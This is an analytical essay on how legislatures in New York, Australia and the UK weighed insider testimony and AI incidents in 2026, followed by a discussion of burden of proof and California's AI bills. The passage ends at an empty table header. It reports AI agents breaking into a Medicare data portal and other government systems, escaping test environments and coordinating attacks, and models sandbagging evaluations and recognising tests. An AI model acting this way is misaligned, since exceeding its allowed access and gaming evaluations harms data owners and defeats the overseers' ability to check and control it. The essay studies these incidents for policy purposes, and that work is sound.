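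Applications for individual permits have followed the 2023 pattern. Los Angeles's transport department asked for a rehearing after Waymo expanded to parts of the city, and the commission refused in its *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024). In January 2026 Waymo applied to expand into more of northern and southern California, including San Diego. The city's transit agency cited the December blackout and objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. It also objected to the effect on taxis and the lack of local control.

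CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff again ruled these were not proper grounds for protest. They referred road safety to the DMV and the policy questions to the open rulemaking. But on 1 May they asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions and keep unaccompanied children out of its cars. The staff did not credit the transit agency for the question about disruptions, which the blackout might have prompted anyway. Waymo responded two weeks later with a description of its response teams and procedures. The staff accepted the answer and approved the expansion on 14 August. The review took 198 days, compared with 54 for Waymo's previous expansion in 2025.

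## How did lawmakers weigh the testimony on frontier AI in autumn 2026?

Unlike California's utilities commission, the lawmakers who questioned frontier AI developers in October 2026 had no applications to decide and no list of requirements to check them against. The New York City Council held its hearing on 5 October, an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October, and a House of Commons committee on 13 October. None of them could approve or block a model, but they could ask questions and then pass or recommend new rules.

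### New York's request for a number

Stan (2026), in *At NYC's AI hearing, ex-lab insiders warn humanity may lose control*, describes the New York session as the council's first for all 51 members since 2022. Three former employees of AI companies testified. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each sent a witness, also by video. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said she would go to court over its absence.

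According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, Menin asked the company witnesses to promise under oath to hold back any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not picked. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe. She added that it had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. Her promise was weaker than the one Menin wanted because OpenAI could still release a model that failed an outside evaluation if the company itself considered the model safe.

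Menin also asked whether the companies would accept legal liability if a model caused serious financial losses, exposed confidential data or contributed to deaths. According to Infobae's *Nueva York impulsa controles para la inteligencia artificial tras una audiencia* (2026), Dwyer replied that OpenAI takes its responsibility for safety very seriously, which left open whether the company would accept liability.

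Menin rebuked Dwyer for answering "I don't know", but no company gave a figure for the worst case. Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not have the company's assessment framework to hand. Alice Friend of Google said no scientific basis was rigorous enough to assign precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks. Logan Graham of Anthropic came closest to an answer, saying the company had spent four years working on how to measure risks, including biological and cyber ones, and published reports on how likely it considered certain threats. Menin told Cahill it was worrying, to say the least, that the companies could not quantify the risk.

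The former employees were more willing to give estimates. Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", possibly ending in extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". If Friend is right about the science, these estimates have no rigorous basis either, but the council can still take them as evidence that some people who have built the technology are very worried about it.

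Other parts of the former employees' evidence were easier to check. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had taken days to find out about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which matches OpenAI's own report. Coxon said that AI writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. The council could investigate this by asking for review records. Turner said he had sent Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, hoping to stop a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. The dates on the documents would largely confirm or refute this.

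Dwyer also offered the council a standard, saying that companies should not train a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that it will stay under human control. Coxon told the same hearing that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet", according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council could test both statements by asking OpenAI for the written case behind the models it is training now.

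Press accounts of the hearing quote former employees, company staff and council members, but no ordinary residents. Residents may still have spoken, since the council's 2024 AI hearing took public testimony. In CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*, Menin said the companies should come to City Hall and answer to the city's 8.5 million people.

### The ten bills

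Menin told a news conference that morning, before anyone testified, that self-regulation was "not going to work". The council already had ten bills to discuss.

Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes most of the package. The broadest bill would ban the sale or deployment of certain AI models in the city unless a third party had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. The validator would examine safety, performance, privacy and whether the model disadvantages particular groups. Fines could reach $25,000 per instance of a violation, so the deterrent depends on what counts as an instance. A large developer could ignore the fine if the city counted one model as one instance, but if it counted each of 10,000 sales, the maximum would be $250 million.

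Other bills would protect employees and some contractors who report AI dangers and let people harmed by foreseeable misuse sue companies that lacked reasonable safeguards. Companies would have to disclose certain safety incidents, and city agencies might have to report them within 24 hours. Infobae also lists a ban on unauthorized AI impersonations of public officials and privacy rules for conversations with chatbots.

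One bill would give residents a clearer role than they appear to have had at the hearing. Anyone could complain to the city's consumer protection department that a company had broken the AI rules, and could receive 25% of any money the city recovered as a result. This would give residents a financial reason to document any unvalidated system they noticed in use.

Coxon was lukewarm about the shutdown requirement. He said that kill switches might help in the short term but were unlikely to be enough, and that development of frontier models needed to slow down. In early October, all ten bills were still under consideration.

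### The Medicare portal

The Australian committee had a specific failure to ask about. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, which operates Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI told the agency about the breach by email in September. The agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

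The portal held Medicare statistics, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays Australia's ABC News. Neither account says the agents opened individual patients' records. The agents belonged to experimental models that OpenAI was still training.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, travelled to Sydney to testify. He conceded that the company's response "was not good enough" and said it had held back to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for some time before it sent the email, but it is not clear from public accounts when it found out. UA.News describes a delay of several months in identifying the problem and informing the government.

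The reporting law that Australia is considering might have shortened that delay, depending on when OpenAI discovered the breach. A three-day deadline would have brought the news forward by weeks if OpenAI discovered the breach in July and did not disclose it, but would have changed very little if the company discovered it only in September.

Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. A government that relies on a company to report breaches has little to check that company's assurances against. Kwon said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites, and Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had looked for unauthorized access to Australian government systems and found none. The committee could not repeat either company's search. OpenAI's search covered about 50 petabytes of data, cost more than $500,000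 a day and was still under way, so Kwon's answer was provisional. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents.

Both companies said they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. The committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, had called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". She and her Liberal deputy, Jonno Duniam, wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, recommending independent safety audits of leading AI companies. The experts conducting the audits would have access to the companies' systems and would have to report risks to the government. Briskey and Duniam also recommended requiring developers to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines.

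The letter supported investment in data centres and proposed allowing companies to train frontier models in Australia if they gave the country's signals intelligence agency early access. The committee planned to publish its final report at the end of November. The government aimed to introduce legislation on data centres and frontier models by the end of the year and expected Parliament to pass it in early 2027.

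### Westminster's three panels

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees first, then put their evidence to the companies, and finished with officials. The official witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) includes no members of the public. Kokotajlo testified alongside Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving. He had also testified in New York eight days earlier, so the two hearings are not fully independent evidence of what insiders think.

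Former employees questioned the industry's safety culture before the committee, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. They also described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can keep staff from raising concerns. A committee can verify much of this by reading the contracts, but would struggle to verify a general complaint about culture.

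The companies disagreed about binding rules. According to Infobae, Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said rules should be mandatory, and Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a binding legal framework when an MP asked him directly, and said the company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already has sector regulators. Support for regulation may be self-interested, because a large developer can absorb the costs more easily than a small one. But the disagreement made it harder for any company to present its preference as the industry's expert judgement.

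Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence of the company's caution. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports him saying that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment". The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but it also shows that the company had trained a model that fell short of its own standards. If OpenAI had judged the model good enough, no British authority could have stopped the release.

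Booth-Smith told MPs, "For our deployed models, we think they are safe." That assurance was narrower than it may have sounded. The agents that opened the Medicare portal, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face, ran on OpenAI models that no customer could use, and an assurance about deployed models does not cover that kind of incident at any company.

Both men said their companies would act on an official warning. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report, says that Anthropic would withdraw a model if the security services or the AI Security Institute presented convincing evidence of danger. OpenAI would investigate at once and could halt training or deployment. But both said their companies do not always control a model that another company hosts. New York's shutdown bill would face the same difficulty, because "a human operator" could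 mean the developer, the hosting company or the customer.

The officials then described how little power the state had. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said that it did not certify, approve or reject models, and acknowledged that it could not stop a company from releasing a model that the institute considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the system was voluntary for the time being. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* had already said in September that the institute had no statutory power, but at the hearing the responsible officials had to confirm it in public. Getting them there had taken some effort. The Business and Trade Committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that a request to meet the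 institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### Which claims the British committee accepted

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came out on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including undefined risk thresholds and weak protection for whistleblowers.

The committee readily accepted evidence against the companies. Its summary cites agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, and OpenAI had admitted to such incidents. The committee also accepted much of the case for AI's benefits, estimating that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure uses the top of an OECD range, in which AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. By the same arithmetic, the bottom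 of the range would give about £120 billion.

The committee was not satisfied with the developers' assurance that they would not release unsafe models. SCL reports that the evidence showed companies applying different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether their systems met them. If one developer held back any model that helped with at least 10% of dangerous biology requests, and another set the limit at 30%, the second would release a model that helped with 20% while the first would hold it back. Both could still truthfully say that they release only models that pass their own tests.

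The committee therefore wants developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, ban deployment and suspend services. Because its powers would cover training and testing, they could have applied to the work in which the summer's incidents began, had it taken place in Britain.

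Under the committee's plan, the institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee chose ministers because they are accountable to Parliament. A developer currently makes much of that decision when it sets its own threshold, and voters can't remove a developer. SCL adds that the committee wants this done openly, so that companies, citizens and MPs can see who chose the limits, what the evidence was and how to challenge the decision.

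This arrangement gives public concern an indirect role. A resident who thinks even a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high is making a judgement about acceptable risk, and her MP can press it on ministers. But ministers would still have to find out how much risk the public would accept, and they won't learn that from a general election fought mostly over other issues.

In its summary, the committee also treats public opinion as a matter of trust. It argues that AI will not spread through the economy if people don't trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged their trust. By that argument, even an exaggerated fear can hold back growth. English planning law similarly weighs fear by its effects on people's lives.

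### The British government's response so far

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, discussed AI on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read out a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was "highly uncertain". Burnham also said that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI tools.

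Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and set out four aims for an international agreement. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists them as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. He hopes the G20 countries will agree to a "Manchester Compact" based on these aims at their summit in November 2027.

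Several of these aims match the committee's recommendations, but the committee wanted action sooner, with an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also warned that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham offered companies the institute's help in evaluating their models, but under that offer alone the institute would still need their consent. The government normally responds formally to a committee's report within two months, so its full response is due in mid-January 2027.

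### Did insiders and incidents count for more than public concern?

| | New York | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who testified | Three former employees and four developers | OpenAI and Anthropic, with academics, unions, creative workers and safety groups due the same week | Four witnesses on the former employees' panel, four developers and three officials |
| Most prominent evidence | Insiders' estimates and the companies' failure to give one | The Medicare breach and OpenAI's admissions about it | Insiders' accounts, the summer's incidents and officials' admissions |
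| What lawmakers would not leave to companies | Regulating themselves | Deciding when to report an incident | Setting and applying their own safety thresholds |
| Result | Ten bills, still under consideration in early October | A letter recommending audits and mandatory reporting | A report recommending a bill and a new regulator |

None of these bodies published a ranking of its evidence, so any answer is an inference. The best clue is in the British report, which states that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks", with a footnote citing answers to questions between 6 and 23 in the committee's oral evidence. Those answers probably came from the former employees, whose panel opened the inquiry. Byrne had also written in September that the warnings of "industry leaders and whistleblowers" showed that Britain's framework was not fit for the future, according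 to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. He did not mention the public in that sentence.

The Australian hearing suggests that lawmakers may not need testimony from insiders to recommend regulation. Reports of the 6 October hearing mention no former employee, yet the committee recommended audits and compulsory reporting, as the British committee did. A documented breach, which the company admitted, seems to have been enough to persuade it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also said they would accept mandatory reporting, which made it easier for the committee to recommend.

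However, public concern may have had its effect earlier. A politician may call a hearing because voters are worried, but quote a researcher when explaining what should happen next. The witness list and final report would not show the voters' influence, just as comparing a proposed rule with the final one does not show what lobbyists achieved before the proposal. Polls showed widespread unease about AI well before October, and Menin and Byrne both hold elected office.

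The testimony may also have changed few minds. Menin already had her bills and her opinion of self-regulation before the hearing. Byrne told Wired, according to Infobae, that he wanted the session to expose the companies' disagreements and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. The witnesses probably did more to supply reasons and details than to persuade either chair.

Lawmakers also seem to have accepted the insiders' account of the problem more than their remedy. Coxon's main request was to slow the development of frontier models. New York's bills would not require a slowdown, the British committee proposed a power to pause risky training rather than a pause itself, and the Australian committee was willing to have companies train frontier models in Australia.

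### Is a city the wrong regulator?

The Associated Press noted that governors have limited power over a technology that crosses state and national borders. Cities have even less power than states. Under that bill, New York could fine a company for selling an unvalidated model in Queens, but it could not have fined OpenAI for the Medicare breach, because the models involved were not on sale. A city is also unlikely to employ people who can judge whether a validator has tested a frontier model properly. If fifty cities chose different tests, developers would spend a lot of money on compliance without necessarily becoming safer.

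Menin answers that New York's laws would be the first of their kind and might prompt the federal government to act. That is a reason to pass a bill even if it does little by itself, though the bill could equally become a weak model for others to copy. The objection is weaker against the more local bills, because a city is well placed to require its own agencies to report incidents or to punish someone who fakes a video of the mayor.

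National legislatures also have limited reach over AI developers, though the problem is milder for them. The British committee observed that most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. If reach were all that mattered, Washington and Beijing would have to do nearly all the regulating, but the KSAT report describes the Trump administration's approach as passive.

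### Do these hearings reward alarm?

OpenAI has admitted breaches that are hard to reconcile with President Trump's claim that fears about AI are a "hoax". A more careful criticism is that future witnesses may conclude that a confident guess is received better than an admission of ignorance. Reports of the New York hearing prominently featured Coxon's prediction about losing control, while Menin called Dwyer "flippant" for saying that she did not know the odds.

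The choice of witnesses can add to the distortion. New York heard from three former employees, all of them alarmed. Most people from the same companies who think the danger is small still work there, so a committee hears their view only from company representatives, whose testimony it has reason to discount. A committee could correct for this by inviting a former employee who disagrees with the others, and by asking every insider what they saw before asking what they predict.

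The complaint is a weaker criticism of what the British and Australian committees later recommended, because the case for audits, incident reports and independent checks does not depend on the insiders' most frightening estimates. A legislator who put the chance of an AI takeover at one in 300 instead of Turner's one in three could still want to know within days that an agent had broken into a health agency's portal.

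## Who should bear the burden of proof when a catastrophe cannot be tested for?

A rule that keeps a model off the market costs a developer much more than a duty to report break-ins. Anyone voting for such a rule has to decide what should happen if nobody can show whether the model is dangerous or safe.

### Why some risks resist testing

The most obvious obstacle to estimating the risk is that no AI system has killed large numbers of people or permanently escaped human control, so there are no past cases to count. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break out of a test environment and work together against a target. But those agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and nobody can calculate from one incident how often agents would escape permanently.

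Evaluators also cannot safely stage a catastrophe. They can ask a model how to grow a dangerous virus and have a biologist grade the answer, but they cannot let a novice follow the instructions and release the virus. They use substitutes, such as written questions or work with harmless microbes, and someone has to judge how far the results apply to a real catastrophe.

Even a good test covers only the version the evaluators had, and developers replace their models every few months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that a developer can also make a model more capable without retraining it, by letting it use more computing power to answer. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

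Some failures may appear only at scale. An evaluator who tested one OpenAI agent by itself could not have seen 1,200 agents passing notes on a message board. Bengio and colleagues also warn that healthcare, finance and education now depend on a small number of models, so one flaw could cause simultaneous failures in many places. A trial in one hospital can't show the effects of the same fault in a thousand hospitals at once.

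The last obstacle is peculiar to AI, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, and this became more common in 2025. In experiments, models have also performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

Nuclear engineers could not stage meltdowns either, but they found a partial solution. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million attempts. AI developers lack reliable failure rates for most of their safeguards, and the failures may not be independent. A model and the model monitoring it could share a blind spot if both learned from similar data. Bengio and colleagues conclude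 that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

Evidence of catastrophic risk can exist without a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great harm. Physicists can make that prediction because they have a well-tested theory of the explosion. No comparable theory connects a model's test scores to the chance of a catastrophe, so the comparison supports using predictions in general more than it supports any particular prediction about AI.

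### How the burden of proof settles the result

Suppose a new model gives a novice useful help with three of the ten steps in making a pathogen. Two biologists disagree about whether the other seven steps would stop a novice, and no experiment can settle the question this year. The model stays off the market if the developer has to prove it is safe, but the developer can release it if the agency has to prove it is dangerous.

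In most disputes, the burden of proof matters only if the evidence is evenly balanced. When a catastrophe can't be tested for, the evidence is usually thin, so the legislators who assign the burden settle most cases before any agency hears them. Which side should bear it depends on whether they think it is worse to block a safe model or to release a dangerous one, and no expert can decide that for them. Public concern is relevant to that choice, though it can't settle the biologists' disagreement.

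Legislators can also adjust how much the side with the burden has to prove. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted two proposals from 2023 that put the burden on developers but set different standards. An open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and for protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. A group of scientists from China and the West asked developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system would not cross certain red lines, and a regulator might be satisfied with much less. In the *Pfizer* and *Telstra* cases, the judges wanted some evidence of a real threat before precaution could count against the company.

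### The case for acting before proof

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early, on weak evidence, may adopt an ineffective or harmful rule, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected when the harm arrives. Waiting is riskier than it sounds because the best models improve from month to month, while a legislature that starts work only when the evidence is strong will usually need years to draft a major law and put it into effect.

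Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a policy. Their writing group included people who have disagreed about how much evidence regulators should demand, among them Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence favours risks that are much easier to study. It is fairly easy, for example, to check whether a language model makes openly hostile statements about a group, but harder to measure subtle bias in how it describes people.

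An unprecedented risk is the extreme case. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine clean flights are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four, and even the shuttle fleet's 24 could not rule out one in ten. NASA also had warnings from engineers, but it gave too much weight to the flight record.

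Companies also influence what evidence exists. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what caused it. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that if engineers describe hazards in emails, an opposing lawyer may later show those emails to a jury. A developer that follows such advice could truthfully tell a regulator that it has no documents describing a danger.

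Bommasani and colleagues cite the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies called for more research long after the evidence justified action. They add that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

These cases prove that companies sometimes demand evidence in order to delay. They are weaker proof that the demand is usually wrong, since cases like these become scandals when the warnings come true. Other alarms faded, such as the fear among some Cambridge residents that recombinant DNA research would cause an epidemic. Tobacco and oil companies also had strong evidence of harm and hid it, whereas AI developers may have none to hide.

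Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with their systems, and they do not want to ban every model that might be dangerous. But they think the same uncertainty is a reason to adopt "process" rules straight away, such as a duty to register a model or report an incident, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including risk assessments by outsiders, documented shutdown procedures and whistleblower protection. By their count, the US government had fully adopted only one of them, a government AI institute, by February 2025.

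Critics object that these requirements would burden developers, and supporters reply that leading companies had already promised to do the most expensive parts. Critics also object that disclosure would lead to harsher rules, and supporters reply that this could happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. The second reply is stronger, because smaller companies have not made those promises and an outside assessment can delay a release even if it finds nothing.

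### The case against precaution

Cass Sunstein's main objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* is that a rule against any step that might cause serious harm can forbid every option, including the precautions themselves. Regulators who delay a new drug protect some patients from its side effects but leave others without treatment. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on one risk, usually the more vivid one.

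AI raises the same problem. If a model can find software flaws, a criminal could use it to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital's engineers could use it to repair the flaws first. A regulator who blocks the model prevents both uses.

Supporters of precaution can reply that Sunstein is attacking an extreme version of the precautionary principle. As usually worded, the principle is only that uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection, so a regulator can still compare the risks on both sides. Sunstein does not object to that version, but he thinks it gives regulators very little guidance.

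Sunstein proposed his own version of precaution for catastrophes, the "anti-catastrophe principle", in *Laws of Fear* and developed it in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). It applies when regulators cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes and one of those outcomes is catastrophic. They should then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein adds that they should look for cost-effective measures and hold back if the precaution would be extremely expensive or carry a catastrophic risk of its own.

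Strict maximin justifies an AI rule only if the rule removes the worst outcome altogether. Suppose an unregulated model could cause a $1 trillion loss, and a rule costing $2 billion would halve the chance of that loss. The worst outcome with the rule is a loss of $1.002 trillion, because the catastrophe can still happen and the public has also paid for the rule. A regulator following strict maximin would therefore reject the rule, even if it cut the risk by 99%. A ban might remove the worst outcome if every developer obeyed it, but most proposals for frontier AI would only make a catastrophe less likely.

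The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), quoted by Casper and colleagues, says of estimates of the risk from human-level AI, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues for improving resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. For example, hospitals could patch their software faster, and companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences. Such measures also help against attackers who don't use AI, so nobody has to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to justify them.

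Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience over restrictions on who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that restrictions would concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that one company's failure could affect everyone. The existing dependence on a few models gives this argument some support.

The main weakness of resilience is that people usually learn to withstand a danger by surviving earlier examples of it, and the lessons of an irreversible catastrophe come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI spreads slowly through institutions, which leaves time to notice problems and respond. That is plausible for harms that depend on companies and officials adopting a system, but less so for an engineered pathogen. Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as a further layer of protection, needed because other safeguards will sometimes fail.

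The lack of data is also a problem for people who oppose restrictions. A decision to leave developers unregulated depends partly on a forecast that no catastrophe will happen, and that forecast is no easier to calibrate than a forecast that one will.

### A break-even calculation

A legislator can avoid having to name a probability by asking how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. Take the same rule, which costs $2 billion and halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss, and call the chance without the rule *p*. On average the rule prevents a loss of half of *p* × $1 trillion, so it breaks even when:

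0.5 × *p* × $1,000 billion = $2 billion

*p* = 2/500 = 0.4%, or 1 in 250

The companies would not give New York's council a probability for the worst case. With this calculation, the council could have asked the easier question of whether the companies would say under oath that the chance was below 1 in 250.

An agency that applies the "more likely than not" standard has to find that the chance of a catastrophe is probably above the break-even point of 0.4%. It does not have to find that a catastrophe will probably happen, which would mean a chance above 50%.

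Testing cannot settle even that claim. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a 0.4% probability at 95% confidence would take about 750 trials without a catastrophe (3 ÷ 0.004), and each would have to be comparable to what the rule covers. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years, nobody can run 750 trials, because each one would be ten years of the whole world using frontier models, with real criminals and mistakes, and millions of copies running at once.

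A developer might prefer to count each release as a trial. Suppose the industry has released 60 frontier models without a catastrophe, and the rule would cost $2 billion per release. The upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe per release would then be about 5%, more than twelve times the break-even level. The earlier models were also less capable, so their record may be a poor guide to the next one. Thousands of laboratory tests do not solve the problem, because they only show how a model behaves in a laboratory.

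An agency that had to prove the chance was above 0.4% would have the same problem, since it has no catastrophes to count. If only a measured frequency counted as proof, whoever bore the burden would lose. In practice both sides would offer partial tests, near misses and expert forecasts, and the agency would have to use its judgement.

The calculation assumes that the rule halves the risk, which nobody has measured either. If the rule cut the risk by only 5%, the break-even probability would rise to 4%. The calculation also leaves out any danger that the rule creates, which was Sunstein's objection. Suppose the rule delayed a model that would have found flaws in the power grid's software, and so added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a different $1 trillion loss. The total cost would then be $3 billion, and the break-even probability 0.6%. Counting delayed benefits, such as new medicines,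 would raise it further.

The calculation also omits points in the rule's favour. Most people will pay more than their average loss to avoid a disaster, which is why they buy insurance. Legislators can repeal a bad rule, though not always in time to save the companies it harms, whereas nobody can reverse mass deaths. Some rules also produce information, which the calculation gives no value to.

The result depends most on the size of the loss. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $1 trillion corresponds to about 77,000 deaths. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the rule would break even at a probability of about 1 in 26 million. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero, so almost any precaution would pass the test, including precautions that contradict each other. Anyone who includes extinction in the calculation therefore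 needs a separate reason to think the danger is real.

### What California decided

California's lawmakers passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut a model down promptly, and assess its risks before using or releasing it. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would not have needed a regulator's approval to release a model, but the attorney general could have enforced the law in court, where the state would normally have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable.

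Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, he objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

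His point about smaller models was reasonable. His point about high-risk settings applies less well to catastrophic risk, because a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's internal prototype was in July 2026.

Newsom did not base these reasons on opinion polls or on any developer's test results. His demand for evidence resembled a letter from Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress, which said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. OpenAI and Meta had opposed the bill, while Anthropic had written that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Newsom's concern for innovation matched the opponents' arguments, but we can't tell from the message alone whether they persuaded him.

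In a May 2025 briefing paper, the Assembly committee described frontier risks as speculative but potentially catastrophic and asked, "How should the Legislature weigh these risks?" It did not answer the question. The committee relied mostly on expert sources, including the first International AI Safety Report. It also cited developers where they supported outside checks, such as Anthropic's view that a company's self-assessment is insufficient. It included a survey of business leaders about audits but no poll of ordinary Californians.

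The expert group that Newsom had asked for advice published its final report three weeks later. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers need not wait for observed harm and can also use simulations, attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier industries as evidence. They advised officials to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with, say, a search engine. They were unsure whether the most extreme warnings were right, but wrote that the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious if they were.

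Bommasani and colleagues took some of their strongest evidence of danger from developers. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The following month, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Public concern played a smaller part in their argument. They cited a survey of 1,500 Californians as a sign of uncertainty and hoped that careful policy would reassure the most worried.

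Some of the group's experts had ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues had criticized an earlier article on evidence-based AI policy for not listing the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, a founder of the AI company World Labs, who also co-led the California group. The article was later amended to note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. But the California group and its critics supported many of the same measures, including outside assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Their agreement is better evidence for those measures than either side's support alone.

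Newsom signed SB 53 that September. It kept SB 1047's computing threshold, even though he had criticized basing a law on model size. Its disclosure and incident-reporting duties are much lighter. Unlike SB 1047, it does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so a developer can release one when the evidence is limited.

SB 53 reflects the experts' advice on disclosure and whistleblowers more than their support for outside assessment. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it, so at least one large developer found its requirements acceptable. Public concern may have kept the subject on the legislature's agenda, but none of the requirements depends on how worried people are.

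### Four rules between a ban and no rule

| Rule | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive | Error it makes less likely | Error it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
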